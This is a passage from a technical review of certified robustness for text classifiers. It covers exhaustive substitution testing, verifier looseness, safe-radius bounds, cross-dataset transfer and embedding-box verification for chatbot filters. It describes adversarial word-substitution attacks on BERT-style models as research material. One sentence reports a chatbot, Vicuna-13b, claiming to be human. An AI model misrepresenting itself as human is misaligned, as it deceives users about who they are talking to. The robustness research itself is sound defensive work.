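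A weak attack can reverse the ranking of two training methods. When tested with HotFlip, the SST model was slightly more robust to typing errors after adversarial training than after certified training, but it scored 47 points lower under exhaustive testing. Adversarial training had used HotFlip to generate its examples, so the model had learned to resist the attack later used to test it. For example, HotFlip failed to change the classifier's answer on "you've seen them a million times", but changing "seen" to "sern" did.

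In these tests, an SST sentence had up to 1,436,026 variants with three typing errors, and an AG News text had up to 260,282 with two.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied the same approach to full-size BERT. They allowed up to five synonyms per word, taken from HowNet and filtered by word-vector similarity. An IMDB review of average length, 215 words, then has at most 204 million variants with exactly three changes. The table shows the share of texts that exhaustive testing certified in a random sample of 200 test texts per dataset. MR is another set of single sentences from film reviews.

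| Dataset | Model | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | LSTM | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| MR | BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | not run |
| IMDB | BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | not run |
| SNLI | LSTM | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| SNLI | BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

The test found an error for every remaining text, so none are undecided. With three changes allowed on IMDB, it found errors for BERT on 38.5% of the reviews and certified the other 61.5%. Certifying one of these reviews took an average of 6,448 seconds (almost two hours), compared with three seconds when only one change was allowed.

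Yang and colleagues describe BERT as the more robust model on all three tasks, but exhaustive testing certified fewer texts for BERT than for the LSTM on SNLI at every limit. Some answers counted as errors on SNLI may be correct, because replacing one word can change how a hypothesis relates to its premise.

Exhaustive testing could also settle much of the gap in Jia and colleagues' SNLI results. With the ordinary bag-of-words model, about 3,750 pairs were neither certified nor successfully attacked, and most hypotheses are short enough to test every combination of substitutions. Most of these pairs are probably robust but the verifier fails to certify them, since Yoo and colleagues' comparison of searches suggests that attacks miss few errors on SNLI.

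### Finding the cause on longer texts

When there are too many variants to test them all, an evaluator can change one part of the verifier or attack at a time and see which undecided texts each change settles.

| Possible cause | Test | Sign that it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The input region is too large | Search the region for any vector that changes the answer | Such a vector exists, but no permitted text produces it |
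| The bounds widen inside the network | Run a tighter verifier on the same region | It certifies more texts |
| The attack misses errors | Run other searches with larger budgets | They break more texts |
| The voting certificate is too cautious | Use more copies | The certified radius grows |

The box drawn around the permitted words also contains points that represent no permitted word. If the network gives a wrong answer at one of these points, no verifier that starts from the box can certify the text, however precise its later steps are. An evaluator can look for such points by following the network's gradient while staying inside the box. If the search finds one, the box has to be made smaller before the text can be certified.

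Huang and colleagues tested the effect of smaller regions by switching from GloVe to counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms closer together. Their verifier could then certify up to 33.2% more sentences, with the largest increase for ordinary training and one changed word. But exact robust accuracy also rose, so some of the improvement came from the network being more robust.

Their region, which multiplies each single change by δ, has another weakness. Xu and colleagues point out that if the first layer processes each word separately, this region gives wider bounds than simply letting every word change at once.

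Xu and colleagues found that linear bounds certified far more sentences than interval bounds on an ordinary transformer. Tighter bounds inside the network may not be the only reason, because the linear method also started from the actual replacement words and applied the limit on changes. Running the linear method with boxes around all words would separate the two effects.

A more elaborate verifier can certify fewer texts than a simple one. Xie and Alanwar tried CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals for the inner layers with linear bounds for the final score, on networks with certified training. It certified 9% to 48% of reviews, compared with 38.5% to 59% for their own interval bounds. An evaluator can run both verifiers and count a text as certified if either one proves it robust.

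They also measured the looseness of interval bounds directly. Let every coordinate of every word vector move by a tiny amount ε. Let W be the resulting drop in the guaranteed lead of the predicted class, and let D be the rate at which the real lead can fall, which they computed from gradients. The looseness is

R = W / (ε · D)

For very small ε, a perfect verifier would have R = 1. R ranged from about 500 to 178,000 for ordinary versions of Mamba, a network that reads text with a fixed-size memory, and two related designs, but was about 2 after certified training. In ordinary LSTMs and related recurrent networks, interval widths typically grew by 17% to 130% with each word, even though the real effect of a small change shrank.

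The ordinary CNN is more puzzling because its R was only 1.56, yet the verifier certified none of 1,000 reviews against synonym replacement. Interval bounds are therefore fairly precise for tiny boxes around the CNN's inputs but useless for boxes that contain real synonyms. Either those larger boxes contain vectors that change the CNN's prediction, or the bounds loosen as the boxes grow. The gradient search described above could help distinguish these explanations.

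**Missed errors.** Yang and colleagues compared three searches on identical lists of synonyms. For BERT on MR, TextFooler found errors in 33.8% of sentences and particle swarm search in 60.7%. Their own method, which resembles beam search but looks ahead to choose the next position, found them in 65.0%. Exhaustive testing with up to four changes found errors in 67.5% of a separate sample, so the best search missed few errors and TextFooler perhaps half. (TextFooler's result is low partly because a success didn't count if it changed more than a quarter of the words.)

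A stronger search sometimes finds no new errors. Xie and Alanwar attacked their ordinary models with a greedy search, then with a beam search and random restarts. Adding a genetic search on 200 reviews produced no further successful attacks, and accuracy under attack stayed between 45.5% and 61.5%. The verifier certified almost nothing, so the gap was around 50 points. The agreement between the searches suggests that the verifier causes most of this gap, but the searches might all miss the same errors.

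Attack accuracy for the ordinary CNN was 48% in these experiments and 7.9% in those of Jia and colleagues. Both used counter-fitted neighbours with the same limits, but the networks and text preparation differed. An attack accuracy from one paper therefore can't replace running the attack on a new model.

A smoothed classifier's certificate is somewhat conservative because the vote is estimated from a sample of copies. In the earlier example, where each copy of a 20-word text showed two words and the predicted class won 90% of the votes, 100 copies certified three changed words and 1,000 certified four. Certifying five would require almost 95% of the votes, so even an unlimited number of copies would not be enough.

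The rest of the conservatism comes from the proof's worst-case assumption about copies that show a changed word. Taking more samples does not relax this assumption. Attacking the vote can show how much of this part of the gap is real vulnerability.

These causes also affect one another. Larger input boxes loosen the later bounds, so the improvements from fixing each problem separately may not add up to the whole gap.

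### The maximal safe radius

An unknown distance can be bounded from above and below in the same way. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines the maximal safe radius as the distance from a text's vectors to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. Computing it exactly is NP-hard. A verifier gives a lower bound by proving that the answer doesn't change within some distance. Any replacement that changes the answer gives an upper bound, which is the distance between the replacement and the original word.

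They looked for such replacements with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the most promising branches of a tree of possible changes. The search tried up to 10,000 neighbours of each word and discarded those of an unsuitable grammatical type. The table shows averages over 100 texts per dataset for changes to one word, using 50-dimensional GloVe vectors. The bounds are fractions of the greatest possible distance in the vector space. NEWS is a collection of short news texts.

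| Dataset | Lower bound | Words with a replacement that changes the answer | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.018 | 39.7% | 0.951 |
| AG News | 0.005 | 22.4% | 0.898 |
| SST | 0.007 | 81.1% | 0.646 |
| NEWS | 0.001 | 96.5% | 0.679 |

On SST, the upper bound is more than 90 times the lower bound. Part of the difference comes from the averaging, because a word for which the search found nothing is averaged in at the maximum distance of 1. On IMDB, this applies to about 60% of words, and the average for the other 40% would be about 0.88.

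One cause of the remaining difference, which doesn't apply to the gap for word lists, is that the upper bound comes from real words while the safe radius covers every point in the space. The nearest point that changes the answer may not represent a word, so even a perfect verifier and a search of the whole vocabulary could produce different distances.

The search can also make replacements that change the meaning of the text. In one review, it replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", and the classifier changed its answer from negative to positive. These replacements give a valid upper bound on a distance, but positive is the right answer for the altered review.

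Trends in the lower bound alone are hard to interpret. La Malfa and colleagues found that the lower bound fell from 0.278 to 0.002 on SST as vectors trained with the classifier grew from 5 to 100 dimensions. They concluded that larger vectors make models less robust, and reported confirming this with the search. But on NEWS, the upper bound rose from 0.679 to 0.727 when the GloVe vectors grew from 50 to 100 dimensions, so looser bounds may explain some of the lower bound's fall.

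They also conclude, from the smaller certified distances for the first words of a text, that LSTMs are less robust to changes in those words. But the bounds for an early word can loosen more, because the word passes through more steps of the network. Comparing how often attacks succeed at each position would be a better test.

Some lower bounds are strong enough to be useful on their own. For some words in IMDB reviews, the certified distance exceeded the greatest possible distance, which proves that no replacement for that one word can change the answer.

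### Why random replacements seldom cause errors

Yang and colleagues also measured how common errors are among a text's variants. For each of 1,000 texts, they drew 5,000 random variants with up to a quarter of the words changed, and calculated the share the classifier got right. BERT got more than 90% of the variants right for 90.66% of IMDB reviews. Yet their attack succeeded on 89.9% of reviews, changing only 4.5 words on average. If both figures hold for the same reviews, then for at least 80% of them, BERT classifies more than 90% of random variants correctly but an attack can still find an error.

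Both results are possible because the errors are rare but easy to reach. Suppose a review has 40 replaceable words with five synonyms each, and the classifier is wrong only when four particular words have all changed to one particular synonym. With six options per word, including the original, the share of wrong variants is

1 / 6⁴ = 1 / 1,296, or about 0.08%

Suppose a text has 40 words, each with five allowed substitutes, and the classifier is wrong only when four particular replacements occur together. Random testing would find it right on about 99.9% of variants, but it is wrong on 6³⁶ of them, or about 10²⁸. If each of the four replacements lowers the score for the correct class, a greedy attack can find them all in at most 800 queries by trying the 200 possible replacements in each of four rounds.

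The sample size can't resolve such small shares. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a share to within ε with probability 1 − δ takes

N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random variants. For ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005, N must be at least 4,794, so 5,000 are enough to locate the share within 2.5 percentage points. They cannot distinguish a classifier that is right on 99.9% of the variants from one that is right on all of them, and only the second is robust.

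Augmentation with random variants achieves little, partly because training rarely includes the combinations that cause errors. In Huang and colleagues' tests with typing errors on SST, augmentation raised exact robust accuracy by only 3.4 points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models such as BERT are usually robust when nobody is attacking them. Their results support this for random choices from the synonym lists, although people don't choose their words at random. The loss of clean accuracy from certified training is harder to justify for someone who expects only ordinary variation in wording and no attacks.

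### Transformers and large language models

Exhaustively testing changes to a few words gives the most informative evidence for transformers of BERT's size, because it leaves no gap between certified and attacked accuracy. No comparable evidence exists for unlimited changes to long reviews. Xie and Alanwar's 2026 measurements cover both certificates and attacks, but only for two-layer networks that are not pretrained and are not transformers.

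Published measurements of the gap for large language models are hard to find. *CluCERT* and the 2026 tests of mixture-of-experts models don't provide one, because their results aren't based on valid certificates.

A small experiment could feasibly measure, apart from a small sampling error, how many texts without a valid certificate for one changed word are nevertheless robust to that change. A 20-word text with five synonyms per word has 100 variants with one changed word. Testing the vote on every variant, with 1,000 random copies of each, takes 100,000 calls to the language model, or ten million calls for 100 texts.

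## Whether results carry over to other datasets

Most results so far come from film reviews and may not carry over to other text. A training method that works on film reviews may produce a weaker model when used on another dataset. A model trained on film reviews may lose certified accuracy when it classifies restaurant reviews. And a method that outperforms others on film reviews may fall behind them on news. Researchers usually retrain their methods on two or more datasets, so there is some evidence about whether training methods and their rankings carry over. For word substitutions, there is almost no direct evidence about moving a trained model to a new domain.

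### The datasets in use

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) surveys 16 earlier methods for verifying text classifiers and lists the 11 datasets used in their experiments.

| Task | Datasets, with the number of classes |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDB (2), SST (5), SST-2 (2), Yelp (2), Rotten Tomatoes (3 or 4), Amazon (5) |
| Inference | SNLI (3), MNLI (3) |
| News topics | AG News (4) |
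| Types of question | CogComp QC (6 or 50) |
| Toxic comments | Toxic Comment (6) |

Six of the eleven concern sentiment, and four of those six consist of film reviews. Half of the 16 methods use IMDB, and only two use no sentiment data at all. (The survey's table swaps the datasets of CISS and RanMASK, but this doesn't affect the counts.)

In their survey, Casadio and colleagues mark only Toxic Comment as safety-critical, and the researchers who used it certified distances around word vectors rather than lists of replacement words. Most of the papers don't explain their choice of data in detail. The survey adds two datasets with clearer practical stakes: 6,800 queries related to asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, and 2,917 medical and non-medical questions.

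Other work tests on a wider range of datasets. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* and Bouri and colleagues use Yahoo! Answers, a collection of forum questions sorted into ten topics, with 1.4 million training texts. Huang, Marchant and colleagues add spam emails and two collections of unreliable news, LUN and SatNews, because attackers may have little incentive to target film reviews or news topics. *CluCERT* adds the mathematics problems of GSM8K, whose answers are numbers instead of classes.

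A perturbation set designed for one task can be wrong for another, such as solving the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The theorem in *CluCERT* covers any replacement of up to d words. If a problem gives Tom 12 apples and then 5 more, changing "12" to "15" changes the right answer from 17 to 20. A valid certificate for one changed word would prove that the model answers 17 to both problems, which is wrong for the second. Certifying mathematics problems makes sense only if the substitution lists exclude numbers and every other word the calculation depends on.

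### The same method on different data

In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained and certified three methods on Yelp and IMDB, using the synonym table of Jia and colleagues. CISS, which adds noise to a vector inside the network, certified 90.58% of texts on Yelp and 76.45% on IMDB. The other two methods also did better on Yelp, by 11 and 15 percentage points. The word vectors that Wang, Yang and colleagues trained for interval bounds did better on Yelp too, with 93.66% compared with 84.78% on IMDB.

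Text length is a possible explanation, because a longer text gives an attacker more combinations to try when every word may change. In a separate attack that edits the text more freely, Zhao and colleagues allowed 10 edits on Yelp and 50 on IMDB, which suggests that their Yelp texts are much shorter. But short texts are not always easier to certify, since Wang, Yang and colleagues certified only 76.95% of the single sentences in SST-2.

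The experiments of Huang, Marchant and colleagues come close to a controlled comparison of datasets, because IMDB reviews average 231 words, the spam dataset's emails average 228, and both tasks have two classes. When CERT-ED deleted 90% of the words, the median certified radius was two edits on IMDB and six on the emails, which is the maximum at this setting. Length and the number of classes cannot explain this difference. The researchers suggest that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, whereas the evidence for tasks such as fake-news detection is spread across the text.

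*CluCERT* similarly attributes its low average radius on SST-2 to short inputs and a few decisive emotional words. The average radius was 3.51 words on AG News, 1.58 on SST-2 and 1.16 on GSM8K, and the order was the same for the three other methods in the comparison. Input length is a doubtful cause, because the method first cuts longer texts to a fixed number of words. The radii are also estimates, not valid certificates, so they are weak evidence about robustness on any of the three datasets.

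Some differences in certified accuracy come from clean accuracy rather than robustness, because a text that the model misclassifies can't count towards certified accuracy. Dividing certified accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correct answers that the verifier can certify. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the best IMDB model had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and a clean accuracy of about 81%. For the bag-of-words model on SNLI, certified accuracy was 72.7% and clean accuracy was about 79%. The verifier certified about 92% of the correct answers in both cases, although IMDB uses long reviews and SNLI uses nine-word hypotheses.

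More classes usually lower clean accuracy, especially when neighbouring classes are hard to tell apart, like four and five stars. This probably contributes to the low results on Amazon reviews, where Ye and colleagues certified 24.92% with a CNN, compared with 81.16% on IMDB. But four-class AG News has a larger average radius than two-class SST-2, so the number of classes alone doesn't determine the result.

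Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so clean accuracy is also useful for checking surprising figures. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% certified accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, where ordinary classifiers usually get between 70% and 80% of the questions right. The 90.7% may therefore be a share of something other than all test questions, or come from an easier version of the task.

The number of synonyms per word should also matter, at least for certificates that depend on a synonym table. Names of people, companies and places dominate many news texts and have few permitted replacements, while the adjectives that carry sentiment often have several. Nobody seems to have separated this effect from the others. A benchmark could do so by publishing the average number of replaceable words per text and of synonyms per word for each dataset.

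Settings that suit one dataset can fail on another. With 95% of the words hidden, RanMASK's clean accuracy was 96.05% on the spam emails and 88.86% on AG News, but 50.00% on IMDB, the same as guessing. In CISS, the setting γ controls how much weight training gives to robustness. The best tested value was 4 on both Yelp and IMDB, but lowering it to 0.25 reduced certified accuracy by 17 percentage points on Yelp and 27 on IMDB. A fair test on a new dataset therefore includes choosing the settings again, using texts set aside for that purpose rather than the test set.

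### Three words in a short text and in a long one

A certified radius of three words is 30% of a ten-word text but only 1.5% of a 200-word text. If each word has five synonyms, the certificate covers 16,176 variants of the short text and about 165 million of the long one. But an attacker who may change a tenth of the words can make only one change in the short text and 20 in the long one.

For methods that hide words, a radius of three is also easier to reach in a long text. If the classifier sees 10% of the words in each copy, three changed words affect at most 30% of the copies of the ten-word text and 27% of the copies of the 200-word text, so the required majority is almost the same. But each copy of the long text shows the classifier 20 words instead of one, so the correct label will usually win the vote by more.

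The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. The table gives results from Huang, Marchant and colleagues, using the deletion rate their paper highlights for each dataset. The last column is the median radius divided by the average length, so it is only a rough guide.

| Dataset | Average words | Words deleted | Median radius, CERT-ED | Radius as share of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 2 | 5.3% |
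| Spam emails | 228 | 90% | 6 | 2.6% |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 2 | 0.9% |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 6 | 2.2% |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 8 | 2.1% |

AG News ties with IMDB for last place when measured in words, but ranks first by a wide margin when measured as a share of text length. The word count is the right measure if the attacker has a fixed number of edits, and the share is more relevant if the edits must remain inconspicuous.

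### Sampling error

Certified accuracy on a test sample is an estimate of certified accuracy on all texts from the same source. If a verifier certifies a share p of n randomly chosen texts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the CNN of Jia and colleagues, with 742 certified reviews out of 1,000, this is

1.96 × √(0.742 × 0.258 / 1,000) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points either way, a range from 71.5% to 76.9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews, and a margin of one point takes about 7,400. The verifier could process all 25,000 test reviews in about two minutes, with a margin of about half a point. Only the much slower attack is a reason to use a sample.

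Comparing two methods can be much more precise when both classify the same texts, because texts that both certify, or that neither certifies, don't affect the difference between them. Suppose one method alone certifies 60 of 1,000 texts and the other alone certifies 30. The difference is three percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.9. Testing each method on a separate sample of 1,000 texts would typically give a margin of almost four points, too large to establish which method is better. Researchers can calculate the smaller margin only if they keep the result for each text.

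Average radii have sampling errors as well. In *CluCERT*, grouping the copies by meaning raised the average radius on SST-2 from 1.51 to 1.58 words. Even with 2,000 texts, the spread of the radii implies a margin of error of about 0.07 words for each average, so the averages alone aren't enough to rule out chance.

None of these margins applies to text from another source. The range from 71.5% to 76.9% comes from IMDB reviews, which are "highly polar", so it doesn't cover restaurant reviews or even lukewarm film reviews.

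### Whether the best method stays the best

In Zhao and colleagues' results, the ranking of methods seems to change between datasets. Interval bound propagation (IBP) with a CNN certified more texts than SAFER on Yelp but slightly fewer on IMDB. Each table cell gives certified accuracy first, then attack accuracy.

| Method | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 83.81% / 84.45% | 68.60% / 74.80% |
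| SAFER | 80.63% / 80.63% | 69.20% / 69.20% |
| CISS | 90.58% / 91.72% | 76.45% / 78.29% |

SAFER's lead on IMDB is only 0.6 points, which chance could easily produce in a sample of 1,000 reviews. The attack results also make the order on IMDB doubtful, because IBP's robust accuracy there could be anywhere from 68.60% to 74.80%. The IBP model may therefore be more robust than SAFER on both datasets, with its verifier proving less of that robustness on IMDB. On Yelp, IBP's lower bound is above SAFER's upper bound, so the order is clear if the attack figure is sound. However, SAFER's certified accuracy equals its accuracy under attack on each dataset. Either the attack broke every text that SAFER couldn't certify, or the paper used the same figure twice.

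Changing the synonym table may matter more than changing the dataset. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews using SAFER with BERT. Zhao and colleagues certified 69.20% with the same method but used the larger synonym table of Jia and colleagues. Other details also differed, but this 18-point drop is larger than SAFER's 11-point difference between Yelp and IMDB.

CERT-ED had higher clean accuracy than RanMASK on four of the five datasets used by Huang, Marchant and colleagues, but some of these leads are much stronger than others. Its leads of 1.4 points on IMDB and 2.0 on SatNews are clearly larger than sampling error. Its lead of 0.4 points on LUN is within the margin of error for separate samples, and its lead on the spam emails amounts to about four emails out of 2,378. RanMASK led by 0.6 points on AG News, which is also within the margin. Comparing the two methods text by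 text might settle the close cases. CERT-ED's certificates also cover more variants, but part of this advantage comes from using edit distance.

The ranking of CERT-ED and RanMASK also depends on the attack. Under TextFooler, CERT-ED had higher accuracy on all five datasets. Under Clare, which can also insert words, RanMASK had higher accuracy on AG News, IMDB and the spam emails, and CERT-ED had higher accuracy on LUN and SatNews. CERT-ED's lead on SatNews reflects only its higher clean accuracy, because every Clare attack on that dataset timed out.

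Averages over datasets hide such differences. Zhang, Hong and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across AG News, Amazon and IMDB. A method could reach that average with similar results on all three datasets, or by doing very well on two and mostly failing on the third.

### A trained model in a new domain

A certificate remains valid when the text comes from a new domain. If a model trained on film reviews classifies a restaurant review, the verifier can still prove that no permitted replacement changes the answer. But the proof may succeed more or less often, and the model's accuracy may change. The synonym lists may also fit less well, so they need a new audit for each new domain. For example, "unpredictable" and "erratic" might be interchangeable in complaints about a restaurant's service, but only "unpredictable" is likely to be praise for a thriller's plot.

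A model's certified and attacked accuracy on a new dataset cannot exceed its clean accuracy there. *Text Classification via Large Language Models* (2023) reports that RoBERTa was 95.99% accurate on SST-2 after training on SST-2 but 88.78% after training on Yelp. Its accuracy on Yelp fell less, from 96.04% to 92.38%, when it was trained on SST-2 instead of Yelp. A large language model that received a few labelled examples in its prompt lost at most about half a point when the examples came from the other dataset. Voting certificates for such models might therefore carry over better, although nobody has shown that they do.

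The closest tests on text use attacks without certificates. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2022) attacked BERT models on datasets they were not trained on. The BAE attack succeeded on 55.4% of the Yelp reviews that a Yelp-trained model had classified correctly, and on 63.7% of those that an SST-2-trained model had classified correctly. Accuracy under attack was about 44% for the Yelp-trained model and 34% for the SST-2-trained one. The SST-2-trained model's clean accuracy was only five points lower, so most of the difference under attack arose because the attack overturned a larger share of its correct answers.

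The same experiments tested a defence called label smoothing, which trains a two-class model to give the correct class a probability of 77.5% instead of 100%. It lowered SemAttack's success rate on Yelp from 93.6% to 36.2% for the Yelp-trained model, but only from 95.8% to 68.2% for the model trained on SST-2. About half the benefit disappeared with the change of domain. Yang, Roth and colleagues also moved models from MR to SST-2, but that is barely a change of domain, because SST was built from the MR sentences.

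*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), by Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, tested whether certified robustness carries over between styles of image. They used a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training voting classifiers on three styles and certifying them on the fourth. For small changes to the pixels, the average certified radius was only about 6% smaller on the unseen style. For some other changes, the radius was larger on photos than on the training styles, although a standard measure of similarity ranked photos as the least similar. That measure could not predict how well robustness would carry over.

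The researchers also trained models on tissue images from four hospitals and tested them on a fifth. Certified accuracy dropped about four times as much as it had for the artistic styles. Clean accuracy can be misleading here. For adversarially trained models, it fell only from 95.3% to 91.4% at the new hospital, while accuracy under attack fell from 83.3% to 61.0%.

Other image studies found larger losses. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) reports that certified robustness fell by up to 56% on images with certain corruptions. In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024), the researchers coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label in training, then reversed the relation in the test. Both accuracy and certified radius fell sharply. A text classifier can learn similar shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues give the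 example of professional reviewers who use more jargon and also judge films more harshly, so that a classifier learns to treat jargon as a sign of a negative review. Certifying the classifier against synonym substitutions doesn't prevent this, because its predictions can stay the same under those substitutions and still depend on jargon.

These studies show that the loss can range from slight to severe, but they can't be used to estimate the loss for text, because noise on pixels is too different from word substitution.

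### How to measure the loss for text

Data for a direct test already exist. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) pairs SST-2 with IMDB, training on each and testing on the other. It also divides Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine (American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese) and Amazon reviews by product. The Yelp groups are a good starting point because they share a task and a website, so they probably differ less in length and style than SST-2 and IMDB. The Amazon groups allow a larger change, such as from shoes to music.

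An experimenter could train one model on each of the four restaurant groups and certify every model on 1,000 test reviews from each group, with one synonym table and equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The important comparison is between models on the same test reviews. Suppose a model trained on Italian restaurants certifies 75% of Italian reviews and 65% of Japanese ones. If a model trained on Japanese restaurants certifies 66% of the Japanese reviews, those reviews are harder to certify, and the change of domain accounts for only one point of the drop. If it certifies 76%, the change of domain lowered the result by 11 points.

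For each combination, the experimenter should record clean, certified and attack accuracy, and the share of correct answers that the verifier certified. If clean accuracy fell but the certified share stayed steady, that would suggest ordinary mistakes in the new domain. If the certified share fell but attack accuracy did not, looser bounds would be the more likely cause.

Each model also needs several training runs, because a single run could be misleading. In the hospital experiment, the standard deviation of attack accuracy over four runs was 1.8 points in the familiar hospitals and 4.5 in the new one. At the speeds that Jia and colleagues report for film reviews, certifying all 16 combinations once would take 80 seconds, and running their genetic attack would take at least two days.

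Someone who wants to use a classifier in a new domain can find an upper limit on its certified accuracy there without any labels. The limit is the share of new texts for which the verifier finds that no permitted replacement changes the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy can't be higher than this share, because it also requires the answer to be right. If the share is 40%, certified accuracy on the new texts is at most 40%, whatever it was on the original test set.

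## Verifying regions that should contain unseen sentences

"Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" mean the same thing but share only the word "a". Replacing words with synonyms can't turn one into the other, so a word-substitution certificate for either question gives no guarantee for the other. Another approach represents each sentence as a single vector, encloses the vectors of a sentence and some of its rewordings in a region, and tries to prove that a classifier gives the correct answer for every vector in that region. A well-placed region should also contain the vectors of rewordings that nobody has written down yet.

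Casadio and colleagues study this approach in *NLP Verification*, using small classifiers meant to filter questions before they reach a chatbot. One detects questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions, so that a rule-based system can answer instead of the language model. Instructions alone did not work well for Vicuna-13b, an open chatbot from 2023. When the researchers told it to answer all questions about its identity with a fixed phrase, it did so little more than half the time, and in at least five cases it said it was human.

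### From rewordings to a box

Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, present a software tool that prepares such verification problems. With the additions in *NLP Verification*, the procedure has five steps:

1. Programs reword each training sentence. They introduce typing errors ("Are you a ronot?"), delete, repeat or reorder words, change the tense, or negate the verb. A language model, either Polyjuice or Vicuna, rewrites whole sentences. No program swaps synonyms, because the language model's versions should already include such changes.
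2. A sentence encoder converts every version into a vector. The tool uses Sentence-BERT, a relative of BERT that produces 384 numbers per sentence, and then compresses them. The classifiers in *NLP Verification* receive 30 numbers.
3. The tool draws a box around the vectors of a sentence and its rewordings.
4. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to answer correctly throughout the boxes. It follows the network's gradients to a point in the box where the classifier does badly, and trains on that point.
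5. A verifier tries to prove that the whole box receives the right class.

The tightest region would be the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the vectors. But constructing it takes on the order of p^(m/2) steps for p vectors with m coordinates. For seven vectors with 30 coordinates, that is 7¹⁵, or almost five trillion. Constructing a box only requires finding the smallest and largest value of each coordinate.

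Boxes fit badly when the vectors lie along a diagonal. The smallest box around the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a square with an area of 1, most of it far from both points. Rotating the data by 45 degrees puts both points on one axis and shrinks the box to the line between them. ANTONIO similarly rotates real data so that the directions of greatest variation line up with the axes.

A single box can also enclose many different sentences, but it may include some from the wrong class. The tool can shrink the box by moving one side just past an unwanted sentence, choosing the side that excludes the fewest wanted ones. It can also sort the sentences into clusters first and draw a box around each cluster. With ordinary training, the verifier ERAN could not verify the single shrunk box for any dataset, and it verified at most about 4% of the boxes around clusters. The main experiments therefore use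 one box for each sentence and its rewordings.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 units and only about 4,000 weights. ERAN, one of the two main verifiers, bounds the network's outputs and is incomplete. The other, Marabou, is complete because it can treat the two straight pieces of each ReLU as separate cases.

### Large regions are useful but hard to prove

Most points in a box are not the vector of any sentence, and some may be the vectors of sentences with a different meaning. This mismatch between the region a verifier checks and the sentences that region should represent is called the embedding gap. Casadio and colleagues measure the gap's effects alongside the verifier's success. Verifiability is the share of regions the verifier proves, and generalisability is the share of unseen, valid rewordings that fall inside proved regions.

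An example with two coordinates shows how improving one of these measures can worsen the other. Suppose the original sentence lies at (0, 0), and the classifier is right wherever the second coordinate is below 0.3 and wrong elsewhere. Four unseen rewordings lie at (0.1, 0.05), (0.35, 0.02), (0.5, 0.08) and (−0.35, 0.15). If a square extends a distance ε from the original in each direction, a verifier can prove that the classifier is right throughout it only if ε is below 0.3. Such a square contains at most one of the four rewordings. With ε = 0.5, the square contains all four, but it also contains (0, 0.4), where the classifier is wrong, so no proof is possible.

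Suppose two known rewordings lie at (0.6, 0) and (−0.4, 0.1). The box around them and the original runs from −0.4 to 0.6 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 0.1 in the second. The verifier can certify this box, which contains three of the four unseen rewordings.

Casadio and colleagues compared fixed-size cubes with boxes drawn around rewordings. R-U-A-Robot has 3,400 regions, one for each question about the chatbot's identity, and the medical dataset has 989. The table gives results for classifiers with ordinary training.

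| Dataset | Region | Test rewordings inside | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | not reported |
| R-U-A-Robot | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% | 1.79% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Box around word-level changes | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% |
| Medical | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% | not reported |
| Medical | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 5.00% | 37.96% |
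| Medical | Box around Polyjuice rewordings | 28.74% | 50.09% | 61.57% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless, since those for the medical questions contained only 10 of 11,209 test rewordings. Cubes ten times as wide contain far more, but ERAN can verify almost none of them.

Boxes around rewordings are easier to verify than the wide cubes even though they are larger on average, so their shape must help. A cube with ε = 0.05 has sides of 0.1 and therefore a volume of 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. On average, the boxes for R-U-A-Robot are slightly larger than this, and those around Polyjuice rewordings are about 200 times as large.

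The evidence that the boxes contain more unseen sentences than the wide cubes is weaker. On the medical data, the difference is 28 rewordings out of 11,209. On R-U-A-Robot it is nine percentage points, but the test may favour the boxes because its rewordings come from the same training sentences and include the same kinds of word change that the tool used to draw them. There are few ways to change the tense of a short question, so some test rewordings are probably identical to ones already used.

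The third column also counts rewordings inside any region, verified or not. Marabou verified fewer than one in eight of the boxes for R-U-A-Robot, so the 47.67% for that dataset is not the share of rewordings with a guarantee.

### Training and the choice of verifier

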